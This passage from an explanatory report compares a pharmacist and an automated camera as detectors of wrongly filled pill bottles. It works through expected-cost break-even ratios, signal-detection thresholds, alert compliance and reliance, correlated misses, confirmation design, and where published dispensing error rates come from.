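| False alarms (of 9,900 right bottles) | 99 | 396 |
| Total errors | 109 | 399 |
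| Accuracy | 98.9% | 96.0% |
| Cost at $100 a miss and $5 a false alarm | $1,495 | $2,280 |
| Cost at $1,000 a miss and $5 a false alarm | $10,495 | $4,980 |

The machine makes 7 fewer misses than the person but 297 more false alarms, or about 42.4 extra false alarms for each miss avoided. The machine is therefore cheaper if a miss costs more than about 42.4 times as much as a false alarm, even though it makes almost four times as many errors in total. If a false alarm costs $5, the person is cheaper when a miss costs $100 (a ratio of 20), but the machine costs less than half as much as the person when a miss costs $1,000 (a ratio of 200).

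The break-even ratio is useful because the pharmacy can apply it without knowing the exact cost of each error. A manager who can't say whether a miss costs 100 or 1,000 times as much as a false alarm can still choose the machine here, because both ratios are well above 42.4. The manager needs a better estimate only if the plausible range includes the break-even point.

The break-even cost ratio depends heavily on the base rate, though. For the same two detectors, it would be about 428 if only 0.1 percent of the bottles were wrong, and about 1.4 at the 24 percent base rate of the pharmacists' experiment. A pharmacy that took its error rates from such an experiment would therefore need to put its own base rate into the formula before deciding. At $1,000 a miss and $5 a false alarm, the person is cheaper whenever fewer than about 1 bottle in 468 is wrong.

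The totals also leave out the cost of using each detector. The machine saves $5,515 in errors, or about 55 cents a bottle, so it is worth having only if it costs at most 55 cents a bottle more to use than the person does. A pharmacy needs to count both the cost of errors and the cost of the detector. Inagaki describes an older strategy, economic allocation, that counts only the cost of the detector and gives a task to a person whenever automating it would cost more than hiring someone.

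### When costs cannot change the ranking

Suppose an improved machine still misses 3 percent of wrong bottles but falsely rejects only 0.5 percent of right ones. It makes fewer errors of both kinds than the person does, so its expected error cost is lower whatever the errors cost, provided that each error costs more than the correct decision it replaces. The formula gives a break-even cost ratio of about −7, but a cost ratio can't be negative, so the two detectors never break even. In a case like this, a study can identify the better detector by counting misses and false alarms separately, without assigning costs to them. If the two detectors have the same rate of one kind of error, the better one is the one with the lower rate of the other kind.

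Making fewer errors in total doesn't guarantee a lower expected cost. The person in the table makes 290 fewer errors than the first machine but has a higher expected cost for most of the cost ratios that a pharmacy would take seriously.

Under Sheridan and Parasuraman's criterion, the detector with fewer false alarms has the lower expected cost as the base rate of faults approaches zero, because there are hardly any faults to miss, and the detector with fewer misses has the lower expected cost as the base rate approaches one. Raising the cost of a miss has the same effect as raising the base rate, because the two are multiplied together in the inequality.

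If the cost of a miss goes high enough, however, neither of the two detectors is the cheapest option. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that without a limit or a cost on false alarms, rejecting everything would catch every error. A pharmacy could reject all 10,000 bottles and have no misses and 9,900 false alarms. It could also accept them all without looking, and have 100 misses and no false alarms. Adding these two policies to the comparison gives four ranges:

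| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Below 1.1 | Accept every bottle |
| 1.1 to 42.4 | Person checks |
| 42.4 to 3,168 | Machine checks |
| Above 3,168 | Reject every bottle |

The last row is absurd as advice because a pharmacy that rejects every bottle dispenses nothing. The problem is the $5 cost assigned to each false alarm. That figure may be fair for one false alarm among many bottles that go out on time, but not for each of 9,900 false alarms that stop the whole business.

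### Criteria other than expected value

The choice can also reasonably rest on criteria other than expected value, some of which Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* names three classical criteria for judging a detector: the Bayes risk (another name for expected cost), the Neyman–Pearson criterion, and the minimax criterion. On the 10,000 bottles, these can lead to different choices.

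Under the Neyman–Pearson criterion, the pharmacy sets a ceiling on the false-alarm rate and chooses the detector with the fewest misses among those that stay under it. If the ceiling is 5 percent, both the person and the machine qualify, and the pharmacy chooses the machine because it has fewer misses. If the ceiling is 2 percent, only the person qualifies. The advantage of this criterion is that the pharmacy doesn't have to estimate how much harm a miss would do. But the choice then depends on the ceiling, and a 2 percent ceiling excludes the machine whether a miss would cause an upset stomach or a death. The criterion makes most sense when the ceiling comes from a real constraint, such as the number of bottles staff have time to recheck.

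If the pharmacy knows the costs but not the base rate, it can use the minimax criterion. It finds the highest expected cost that each detector could have at any base rate, then chooses the detector for which that figure is lower. At $1,000 a miss and $5 a false alarm, the worst case for both detectors is that every bottle is wrong. The person would then cost $100 a bottle and the machine $30, so the pharmacy would choose the machine, as it did under expected cost.

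But minimax would still favor the machine if a miss cost only half as much as a false alarm. The choice changes at a cost ratio of 0.4 under minimax, compared with 42.4 under expected cost at a 1 percent base rate. The gap is so large because the minimax choice depends on a base rate that no pharmacist would find plausible. Restricting the base rate to a plausible range, say 0.1 to 2 percent, would make the criterion more sensible, although someone would then have to justify the range.

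Other criteria concern the state of the person left to supervise. Parasuraman's *Designing automation for human use* (online 2010) makes the primary test of a design its effects on human performance, including mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. An expected-cost total for one year could miss some of these effects. A pharmacist who hands the checking over to a machine may still be good at it after one year but noticeably worse after five, and the pharmacy would discover this when the machine broke down.

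These criteria can also conflict with each other. Inagaki describes a computer simulation by Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki of the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear plant. They compared three levels from Sheridan's scale, in which the computer acted only with the operator's approval, acted unless the operator vetoed it in time, or acted first and then informed the operator. The version with the veto had the shortest expected time to complete the tasks, but the third and most automated version gave the operator the lightest mental workload. A designer would have to decide how many seconds of delay a lighter workload is worth.

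### Comparing modes of automation

The simulation also compares modes of automation, another use that Sheridan and Parasuraman propose for their method. The designer treats each mode as a separate detector, with its own miss rate and false-alarm rate, and calculates its expected cost.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the functions that a machine can take over into four: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree, so there can be many modes to compare. A pharmacy machine might photograph every bottle automatically (acquisition), calculate how closely the pills match the reference picture (analysis), recommend accepting or rejecting the bottle (decision) and leave it where it is until a person moves it (action).

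The mode in which software is used can change the errors, so a measurement from one mode may not hold for another. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searching for rare cancers with computer cues made fewer false alarms when they used the system interactively than when it gave its cues automatically.

Modes can also differ in what happens when the automation fails. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues that found a "lumberjack effect". As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people became worse at taking over after a failure. A designer who compares modes only when the automation is working will therefore tend to favor the most automated one, so the comparison should also include failures, weighted by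 how often they occur. Suppose that the machine in the pharmacy is out of service for 2 percent of the bottles, and that the person who takes over is out of practice and misses 30 percent of wrong fills instead of 10. The average miss rate is then 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 30, or about 3.5 percent. That is still far better than the person alone, but in a plant where a single miss could be a catastrophe, the extra half a percentage point might matter a good deal.

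### How well anyone knows the rates

Sheridan doubted that designers would have the figures. In a 2002 passage about the Fitts list, quoted by Inagaki, he said that using the list requires data that depend on the context and "are mostly unavailable". He thought designers should keep the facts about what people and machines do best but stop comparing the two, since they are complementary. This is surprising from the co-author of a criterion that compares them, although he was criticizing a general list, and designers can at least use the criterion to decide which data to collect.

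The data are hard to collect because faults are rare. At a 1 percent base rate, the pharmacy would have to check about 10,000 bottles to include 100 wrong ones. Suppose it tested both detectors on 100 wrong bottles, and the person missed 10 and the machine missed 3. A rough 95 percent interval for the difference in miss rates runs from about 0.2 to 13.8 percentage points. Even if the false-alarm rates were known exactly, the break-even ratio could be anywhere from about 22 to more than 1,200. The pharmacy's cost ratio of 200 falls within that range, so the test would not settle the choice.

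A pharmacy could save time by planting wrong bottles as a test, but people may behave differently when tested. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* notes that the classical criteria assume a detector as consistent as a physical sensor, whereas fatigue, mental load and attitudes to risk all affect human judgment. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, volunteers looked for rare cancers under different kinds of feedback. Those in the "bad" feedback condition missed fewer cancers than a control group, and those in the "good" condition did about as well as the control group. A miss rate therefore describes a person under particular conditions, including the feedback they have received on their work.

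Display design also affects the miss rate. Sheridan and Nadler describe a 1972 flight on which the whole crew was busy with a faulty landing-gear light. Nobody noticed that the autopilot had stopped holding altitude, and the plane descended into the Everglades. Most later autopilots sound or flash a warning when they disconnect, and some continue until the pilot responds. About two decades after that crash, the crew of an Airbus A300 off Florida did not notice that the automatic throttle had disengaged. The display indicated this by turning a green label amber and switching off a button light. The aircraft slowed to almost 40 knots below the speed the crew had set, then stalled. An analyst measuring how often pilots miss a disconnected autopilot would find different rates with a persistent alarm than with a color change, and might wrongly attribute the difference to the pilots.

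The rates also depend on how readily each detector rejects, and this matters more for the 10,000 bottles than the table suggests. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* uses a standard model in which the evidence about each item varies along a bell curve. In simplified notation, the miss rate is

m = Φ(a − d)

Here *a* is the cutoff that produces the chosen false-alarm rate, *d* measures how well the evidence separates right items from wrong ones, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that falls below a value. For the person, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent gives an *a* of 2.33, and a miss rate of 10 percent then gives a *d* of 3.61. For the machine, *a* is 1.75 and *d* is 3.63.

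If this model is right, the person and the machine are almost equally good at telling right pills from wrong ones. The machine merely rejects bottles on weaker evidence. If a person did the same and falsely rejected 4 percent of the right bottles, they would miss about 3.2 percent of the wrong ones, and their errors would cost about $5,140, within $200 of the machine's. Before buying the machine, the pharmacy should ask whether its staff could reject more bottles when in doubt. Trying this would cost little, though staff may not be able to keep to a new standard through a long shift.

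### Costs that change

The inequality uses one fixed cost per miss and one per false alarm, but the cost of a false alarm may well rise as false alarms accumulate. Suppose the staff can recheck 100 bottles in quiet moments at $5 each, but every further recheck requires overtime and costs $25. The person's 99 false alarms still cost $495, but the machine's 396 now cost $7,900. At $1,000 per miss, the machine's total is $10,900 and the person's is $10,495, so the person is now cheaper even though the error rates haven't changed.

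False alarms can also make people ignore or resist a system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts an elevator with an automatic system that keeps military aircraft from hitting the ground. An elevator door should almost never miss a person standing in its way, and a false alarm is tolerable because there are usually stairs. In the aircraft, false alarms had to be very rare for pilots to trust the system, even though a miss can kill the pilot and a simple cost ratio would therefore justify a great many of them. An analyst who counted a false alarm there as only a few seconds of unwanted climb would have left out the larger cost, which is that pilots might stop trusting the system.

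Costs can also change from one minute to the next. According to Inagaki, if an engine catches fire during takeoff, the cockpit delays the fire bell until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet or about 25 seconds have passed since it reached decision speed. Although the fire is real, a loud bell at that moment could do more harm than a short delay, so even a correct detection can have a cost that depends on when it comes. The general form of the inequality can include this cost in C_catch, provided the analyst doesn't set that term to zero out of habit.

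The two detectors may also miss different errors. Sheridan and Parasuraman treat costs as independent of the choice between person and machine, but a tired person and a camera probably won't confuse the same pills. If the machine's three misses tended to involve two strengths of a dangerous drug that look alike, they could cost more than $1,000 each. At an average above about $2,838, the machine would lose its advantage even if the person's misses still cost $1,000 each. Giving each detector its own C_miss would fix this, but the pharmacy would then need to know which drugs each detector misses as well as its miss rate.

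### One detector or the other

A pharmacy can apply the criterion separately to different groups of bottles instead of choosing one detector for all of them. Suppose that a miss costs $4,600 for 2,000 of the 10,000 bottles and $100 for the other 8,000. The average is still $1,000, and both groups have the same base rate and error rates as before. The cost ratio is 920 for the first group and 20 for the second, so the machine should check the first group and the person should check the second. Dividing the work this way costs $4,352, $628 less than having the machine check every bottle.

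The pharmacists in Zheng and colleagues' focus group wanted the reverse, with close human involvement for high-risk drugs and more machine checking for low-risk ones. The difference comes from the invented rates, which give the machine fewer misses than the person. If the person had fewer misses and more false alarms, the same rule would assign the high-risk drugs to the person. The pharmacists' preference therefore implies a belief that people miss fewer errors than machines do, at least with high-risk drugs, and a pharmacy could test that.

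The better detector can also change over time. Inagaki objects to fixing "who does what" in advance, because an operator who is better at a task in the morning may be worse at it after hours of work or under time pressure. He analyzes an aircraft that gets an engine-failure alert as it accelerates down the runway. The pilot is supposed to abort the takeoff below a speed called V1, and from V1 onward to continue and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has only a second or two to recognize the alert, understand it, decide and start to act. The alert may be false, the pilot may misread the situation or hesitate, and the cost of a wrong or late decision depends on the circumstances.

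Inagaki calculated the expected loss after the alert has gone off and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have the authority to decide. The pilot should have it far below V1, and the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, the choice depends on the situation. This result counts against assigning authority permanently, but it supports using expected costs, because Inagaki reached it by calculating them for each situation. He also found that leaving the pilot in charge at all times would require a display that shows "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure". In a later experiment by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority was handed back and forth.

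Handing over control also has drawbacks. In one experiment that Inagaki reviews, a tracking task switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and switching too often disrupted performance. People may also lose track of who is in charge. A pharmacy that divides its work by drug avoids most of these problems, because the label shows who should check the bottle. If the person and the machine check the same bottle instead, choosing the best settings for each separately is not enough. *Systems with Human Monitors* shows that the best setting for an automated monitor alone does not give the best performance when a person acts on its alerts.

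## Setting alerts when a person makes the final decision

A machine that checks pill bottles has an alert threshold, the strength of evidence at which it reports a fault. The comparison of the person and the machine treated their thresholds as given, although most of the difference between the two came from those thresholds. If the machine acts alone, the best threshold is determined by the consequences of missed faults and false alarms. If a pharmacist decides what to do about each alert, the best threshold also depends on how the pharmacist responds.

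### How costs set the threshold

The bell-curve model used to compare the person and the machine comes from signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020, *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*). The theory separates a detector's sensitivity (*d* in the model) from its threshold.

Suppose a camera scores every bottle on how badly the pills match the reference picture. Wrong bottles tend to score higher, but the scores overlap. Let w be the share of wrong bottles that get a particular score and r the share of right bottles that get it. The likelihood ratio for that score is w/r. For example, if 6 percent of wrong bottles and 2 percent of right ones get the score, the ratio is 3.

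With a base rate of p, the bottles with this score include p × w that are wrong and (1 − p) × r that are right, as shares of all bottles. Accepting them costs p × w × C_miss, and rejecting them costs (1 − p) × r × C_false, if correct decisions cost nothing. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when

w/r > [(1 − p)/p] × (C_false/C_miss)

The right-hand side is the best threshold. This is the same expected-cost inequality, applied to each score instead of to the whole detector.

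If 1 percent of bottles are wrong, there are 99 right bottles for every wrong one. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 99, so the machine should reject a bottle only if its score is at least 99 times as common among wrong bottles as among right ones. If a miss costs 200 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 99/200, or about 0.5. The machine should then reject even some bottles whose scores are more common among right bottles than among wrong ones.

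The table applies both thresholds to the invented machine and its 10,000 bottles, using the bell-curve model.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold | Alerts | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 81 | 29 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 617 | 2 | 519 |

The camera is the same in both rows. Only the cost ratio has changed, and it has multiplied the alerts by more than seven.

The formula can also be used in reverse to find the cost ratio for which an existing setting is best, even if no one considered costs when choosing it. The machine's original setting, with 3 misses and 396 false alarms, corresponds to a threshold of about 0.79, which is best if a miss costs about 125 times as much as a false alarm. The person's setting is best if the ratio is about 15.

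The threshold also depends on the base rate. If engineers tuned the machine for a cost ratio of 200 on test bottles of which 24 percent were wrong, they would set the threshold at about 0.016. In a pharmacy where 1 percent of bottles are wrong, that machine would reject about a quarter of the right bottles, nearly 2,500 of them.

### Why most alerts are false

As with the checkbox aid, most of the machine's alerts are false when few bottles are wrong. At its original setting and a 1 percent base rate, 97 of its 493 alerts, or about 20 percent, are true. At a 24 percent base rate, 88 percent would be true.

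Parasuraman and P. A. Hancock analyze this problem for collision warnings in cars, in a chapter of *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (Scerbo and Mouloua, 1998). Their hypothetical system detects more than 99 percent of impending collisions and has a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent. If 1 event in 1,000 is an impending collision, 1 alarm in 6 is true. If 1 event in 10,000 is an impending collision, 1 alarm in 50 is true.

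An alert threshold can be right even when most of the alerts are false. The pharmacy's machine raises about four false alarms for each wrong bottle it catches. At $5 each, those false alarms cost about $20, and catching the bottle avoids a $1,000 miss.

Parasuraman and Hancock nevertheless want designers to guarantee a minimum share of true alarms. They calculate that their system needs a threshold of at least 181 for 80 percent of alarms to be true when 1 event in 1,000 is an impending collision. By the cost formula, that threshold is best only if a missed collision costs about five and a half times as much as a false alarm, and that ratio is far too low for an event that can kill someone. The threshold would also raise the miss rate from under 1 percent to about 7 percent.

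People respond less often, and more slowly, to alarms that are seldom true. The cost formula leaves this out, so it holds only if someone acts on every alert. Suppose the pharmacy is choosing between the 0.5 threshold, which produces 617 alerts, and a stricter setting, which produces about 189, nearly half of them true. If the pharmacist acts on every alert, errors cost about $4,800 at the 0.5 threshold and $10,100 at the stricter setting. But if the pharmacist dismisses more than about 1 in 18 alerts unread at the 0.5 threshold and none at the stricter setting, the stricter setting is cheaper. A designer therefore needs to know how often people ignore alerts at each setting.

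### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

Researchers distinguish between compliance, which is acting on an alert, and reliance, which is not checking when there is no alert. *On the relation between reliance and compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) describes them as tendencies that a person can have to different degrees.

Expected cost indicates how much a person should comply with alerts and rely on their absence. At the machine's original setting, a bottle with an alert has about a 20 percent chance of being wrong, so accepting it without another look has an expected cost of nearly $200. Complying with the alert costs about $4. Only 3 of the 9,507 bottles without an alert are wrong, so accepting them unchecked has an expected cost of about 32 cents a bottle. Even a perfect second check would be worth doing only if it cost less than that.

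*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. In the study, 32 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge for failures. Some had no aid, some had a perfect one, and the others had an aid that either raised many false alarms or missed many failures. Each imperfect aid was right in 48 of the 80 trials.

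False alarms did more harm than misses. Sensitivity in detecting failures was 3.03 without an aid, 2.61 with the aid that missed failures and 2.04 with the aid that raised false alarms. Students with the false-alarm aid went along with only 35 percent of its false alarms. They also followed the target less well than students with the perfect aid, even when no alarm had sounded. Dixon and colleagues conclude that these students were checking the gauge while the aid was silent, so false alarms had reduced reliance as well as compliance. Misses appeared to reduce only reliance.

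This test was extreme because failures occurred in half the trials and the false-alarm aid sounded in 72 of 80, so its alarms carried very little information. A pharmacy's alerts would be much rarer. Still, the result suggests that $5 may be too low a cost to assign to a false alarm. If 396 false alarms made the pharmacist spend an extra 10 cents' worth of time on each bottle that triggered no alert, they would add about $950 to the total cost, or $2.40 per false alarm.

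### When a pair beats its better member

Someone who uses an aid well applies a lower threshold for acting after an alert than without one. The cost formula gives both thresholds when the base rate is replaced with the chance that the bottle is wrong given whether the aid gave an alert. At a cost ratio of 200, the pharmacist should reject an alerted bottle unless its appearance is at least about 49 times as typical of a right fill as of a wrong one. Without an alert, the pharmacist should reject the bottle only if its appearance is at least about 16 times as typical of a wrong fill as of a right one.

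If the hypothetical person did this perfectly, and their evidence were independent of the machine's, the pair would make about 0.6 misses and 141 false alarms in 10,000 bottles. Those errors would cost about $1,350, compared with $4,980 for the machine alone.

This is close to the best case, because the two have almost the same sensitivity. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the highest sensitivity that a person and a yes-or-no aid can reach together. A good approximation is

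d_pair = √(d_H² + d_A² − 0.3 × d_H × d_A)

where d_H is the person's sensitivity and d_A the aid's. In their calculations, a person and an aid with sensitivities of 1 could reach about 1.3 together. Giving that person an aid with a sensitivity of 0.5 raised the figure only to 1.08. With an aid at 2, the pair reached 2.06, so the person added almost nothing.

To reach these maximums, the person has to give the aid the right weight. Meyer and Kuchar call this weight "trust" and measure it by how far apart the person's two thresholds are. (Trust more often means the attitude that an aid will help someone achieve their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable.) With too little trust, the pair performs like the person alone, which wastes a good aid. With too much, the pair performs like the aid alone, which is worse than having no aid if the aid is poor. When the person and the aid have similar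 sensitivities, misplaced trust loses the benefit of pairing them but does little further damage.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports an experiment that shows the first of these failures. Sixty students sorted rectangles into intact and defective items by length. They earned a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective one. For half the students the two kinds of item were hard to tell apart, with a sensitivity of 1. When these students had an aid with a sensitivity of 2.3, which caught 87 percent of defects, they reached a sensitivity of only 2.0, so they would have done better to follow the aid every time.

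The students set their two thresholds about half as far apart as they should have. Even ideal use of the aid would barely have improved on the aid alone, so asking these students to exercise judgment had a real downside and almost no possible benefit. The pairing worked better on easier items, where the students and the aid each had a sensitivity of 2.3. Those students reached 2.6 with the aid, which was better than the aid alone but below the possible 3.0.

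Meyer and Kuchar review wider evidence that people tend to give good aids too little weight and useless ones too much. An aid can still be worth having for other reasons, such as making the task less tiring, but the designer should be able to name the benefit.

### Misses that happen together

In the invented example, the person misses 10 percent of wrong bottles and the machine misses 3 percent. Multiplying these rates to conclude that both will miss only 0.3 percent of wrong bottles is valid only if their failures are independent. The same condition applies to the safeguards in the process plant.

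Suppose that 10 of the 100 wrong bottles contain look-alike pills. The person misses 55 percent of these and the machine 21 percent. On the other 90, the person misses 5 percent and the machine 1 percent. Their overall miss rates are still 10 and 3 percent, but the share that both miss is

0.1 × 0.55 × 0.21 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.012

or 1.2 percent, four times the product. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give the general rule in a study of breast X-rays:

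joint miss rate = m_H × m_A + covariance

The covariance measures how far the cases that are hard for the person are also hard for the machine. Here it is 0.9 percentage points. If it is negative, the pair performs better than the product suggests. A machine that is good at the cases people find hardest could therefore be valuable even if it is mediocre at everything else.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that an AI assistant improves safety because its errors are entirely distinct from a person's. In its example, a researcher finds 80 percent of hazards and an assistant finds 70 percent. Multiplying their miss rates gives a combined miss rate of 6 percent, but if the assistant misses everything the researcher misses, the combined rate is 20 percent and the assistant has added nothing. The calculation also counts a hazard as found if either one finds it, although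 a person can overrule a correct alert.

The assumption that a person and a model make errors independently is more plausible for easy cases, where people's mistakes are mostly random slips. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) gives this reason for assuming independence, and notes that the assumption fails when the same visual flaws mislead both the person and the model. Errors can overlap a great deal, at least among people. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) examined trios drawn from the most accurate tenth of a group of forecasters. All three were wrong on 2.95 percent of questions, about 20 times the 0.15 percent that independence predicts.

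In the look-alike example, the pharmacist misses 40 percent of the bottles the machine misses, although they miss only 10 percent overall. Reliance on the machine could produce the same 40 percent without any look-alike pills, if the pharmacist stopped looking closely at bottles the machine had passed. The pharmacy would need to know which cause was responsible, because a different camera might help with look-alikes but not with inattention.

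To reduce inattention, the pharmacy could change the order of the work. Strigini and colleagues describe two procedures for reading X-rays. In one, the reader studies the films first and then looks at the computer's marks. In the other, the reader sees both together, which is faster but lets the marks influence the reader's judgment. They warn that readers told to use the first procedure may drift into the second without noticing.

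A pharmacist who looks carefully can still misuse overlapping evidence. If glare hides part of a pill's marking in the photograph, the pharmacist and the program may both misread it, and the pharmacist may take their agreement as confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who counts shared evidence twice in this way. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) finds, in a related model, that a more capable AI can make such a human-AI team less accurate. If the person weighed the evidence correctly, the team would always be at least as accurate as its better member. Both results come from models, so they don't show how often pharmacists double-count.

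### The costs inside a recommendation

Suppose the camera's evidence indicates a 2 percent chance that a bottle was filled wrongly. Rejecting the bottle is the better choice if a miss is more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm. A machine set for a ratio of 125 will recommend rejecting it. A pharmacist who knows that the bottle holds a mild antacid, and thinks a ratio of 20 is about right, will accept it. The machine's recommendation and the pharmacist's decision differ even though both may be based on the same 2 percent estimate.

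If an aid displays "2 percent", the pharmacist can judge how serious each kind of error would be, but a display of "reject" already reflects such a judgment, usually through a threshold that an engineer chose and the pharmacist has never seen. A pharmacist who weighs the errors differently may think the recommendation is a mistake and refuse it. A researcher who counts how often people follow the aid may then record the refusal as distrust. Meyer and Kuchar avoid this problem in their maximums by assuming that the person and the whole system have the same payoffs.

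Displaying the probability isn't always better, because it gives the pharmacist another calculation for every bottle, and the experiments suggest that people adjust their thresholds too little. Inagaki's pilots had a second or two to act and needed a display that showed "Go" or "Abort". A pharmacy has more time, and it could also set a separate threshold for each group of drugs and tell the staff what cost ratio each one is based on. The pharmacist could then see whether a disagreement with an alert was about the pills or the cost ratio.

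### When to ask for confirmation

If an aid can act as well as recommend, the designer also has to decide when it should ask before acting. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) proposes a rule for home systems that recognize pills, issue reminders and record doses. The rule is based on how severe an action's consequences are and how routine the action is.

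| | Less severe consequences | More severe consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Routine action | Automate, with clear feedback | Automate, with immediate undo or review |
| Unusual action | Automate, with review or explanation | Require confirmation first |

The table requires confirmation only when an action is both severe and unusual. Elsewhere, You and Zhou suggest confirmation for actions that are rare or high-risk, which would cover many more cases. Their examples include dose changes, prescription updates and sharing a patient's data.

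Expected cost supports part of this rule. Suppose a confirmation takes 10 cents' worth of someone's time and catches half of the errors. If an error costs $1,000, confirmation is worthwhile when more than 1 action in 5,000 is wrong. If an error costs $10, more than 1 in 50 would have to be wrong. How unusual an action is matters only indirectly, because unusual actions may go wrong more often and people may read prompts more carefully when they rarely see them.

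You and Zhou's evidence is about what people prefer. They drew up the table before the study and used it to choose three scenarios: a dose taken on time, a late or missed dose, and a wrong medicine. Participants went through the scenarios using placebos or empty containers and a prototype that asked for confirmation, acted but offered an undo button, or acted without either. Of the 53 people recruited, 32 tried all three versions, and only 27 gave complete answers on some of the scales.

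Seventeen of the 32 participants ranked the undo version first, 12 preferred confirmation and 3 preferred full automation. The difference between undo and confirmation was not statistically significant. On a five-point scale for safety and reassurance, full automation averaged 3.22, confirmation 4.22 and undo 4.09. This is fair evidence that people who try such a system want some way to correct it.

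The study is much weaker evidence for the table. Participants filled in the main questionnaires after completing all three scenarios with each version, so their ratings can't show whether they wanted confirmation for the wrong medicine but not for a routine dose. Interviews with 11 older adults come closer to showing this. Five preferred full automation, some because poor memory or difficulty with small screens made repeated confirmations a burden. But several of the five still wanted to confirm exceptions such as a possible wrong medicine or a change of dose.

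The study didn't measure whether confirmation prevents harm. The prototype's recognition process was the same in every version, and You and Zhou didn't test its accuracy. A person who habitually presses "confirm" could feel safer without catching any more errors. Undo can correct a wrong entry in the medication record, but it can't reverse a dose that someone has already swallowed.

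## Estimating probabilities and costs in medication dispensing

Most of the examples so far used made-up costs of $1,000 for a miss and $5 for a false alarm. Real costs are hard to find. The American Public Health Association (APHA) acknowledges in a policy text that the types, frequency and costs of dispensing errors in outpatient pharmacies are not clearly understood. A pharmacy can still use the formula, but it will have to guess several of the inputs, and some published figures don't measure what they appear to.

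The phrase "error rate" can refer to the base rate of wrong fills, the miss rate of the check, or the chance that a patient who receives a wrong bottle comes to harm. If staff fill 300 of 100,000 bottles wrongly, 60 of these pass the check, and one patient falls ill, the pharmacy could truthfully report an error rate of 0.3 percent, 0.06 percent or 0.001 percent. Multiplying the base rate, the miss rate and the chance of harm gives the last figure, as in the conditional form of the risk formula.

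### Where 0.25 percent comes from

*Performance evaluation of a prescription medication image classification model* (Lester, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites 278 errors in 109,558 prescriptions, or 0.25 percent, for wrong drugs, wrong strengths and wrong labels. The figure comes from a 2012 study by Scott and colleagues of telepharmacies in North Dakota, where a pharmacist at a central pharmacy supervises technicians at a remote one by video. According to Pharmacy Times' *Rural Telepharmacies Do Not Have Higher Error Rates* (2012), staff at the 24 sites recorded 1,526 mistakes in those prescriptions, a rate of 1.4 percent. They caught 1,276 before the medication left the pharmacy, and the other 250, or 0.23 percent of prescriptions, reached patients.

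The 278 is most likely the number of filling mistakes at all the sites, whether or not anyone caught them. It can't be a count of errors that reached patients, because there were only 250 of those, so the 0.25 percent is not another version of the second figure. *Do remote community telepharmacies have higher medication error rates* (Friesner, Scott and colleagues, 2011) covers the same remote sites and divides the mistakes by stage. While filling bottles at those sites, staff picked the wrong drug, picked the wrong strength or attached the wrong label 168 times. Adding the wrong drugs and strengths that staff typed in when they entered prescriptions would take the total for the remote sites alone past 278.

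That makes 0.25 percent an estimate of the base rate. Across these sites, 16 percent of recorded mistakes (250 of 1,526) reached patients. If the same share applies to filling mistakes, a pharmacy that used 0.25 percent as the rate at which wrong bottles reach patients would overstate that rate about sixfold.

Anyone buying a camera also needs to know at which stage mistakes happen. Across the remote sites and eight comparison pharmacies, Friesner and colleagues counted 1,633 mistakes, of which 1,147 came from entering the prescription and 394 from filling the bottle. Entering the prescription was also the most common source of mistakes in *Quality-related events reported by community pharmacies in Nova Scotia* (2018). If someone types in the wrong drug, the pills will match the wrong label, so a program that compares the two will accept the bottle.

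### Where 1.5 percent comes from

The other common figure is a pooled estimate that Zheng and colleagues take from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of community pharmacy error rates in the USA* (Campbell, Patel and colleagues, 2018), which combined nine studies covering 1.46 million prescriptions. The rates in those studies differ greatly, partly because the studies looked for errors in different ways.

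| How the errors came to light | Pooled error rate |
|---|---|
| Secret shoppers presented prescriptions and inspected what they got | 37.1% |
| Observers watched staff at work | 1.8% |
| Researchers reviewed records | 0.5% |
| Staff reported their own errors | 0.1% |

The secret shoppers' figure comes from only 200 prescriptions, which the researchers created for the studies. In one of the two studies, shoppers presented orders for one of five drugs while a television crew filmed with hidden cameras. The pharmacies deviated from the order in 22 of 100 cases, but Friesner and colleagues report that only 3 percent were potentially harmful.

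At the other extreme, one review of records found 43 errors in 1,420,091 prescriptions, or 0.003 percent. It searched a database for confusions between drugs with similar names, using patients' diagnoses to infer which drug the doctor had meant. A search like this can't find a bottle with the wrong pills in it, because the record shows only the drug that was supposed to be there. The review supplied 97 percent of all the prescriptions, and when Campbell and colleagues left it out, the pooled rate rose to 2.5 percent.

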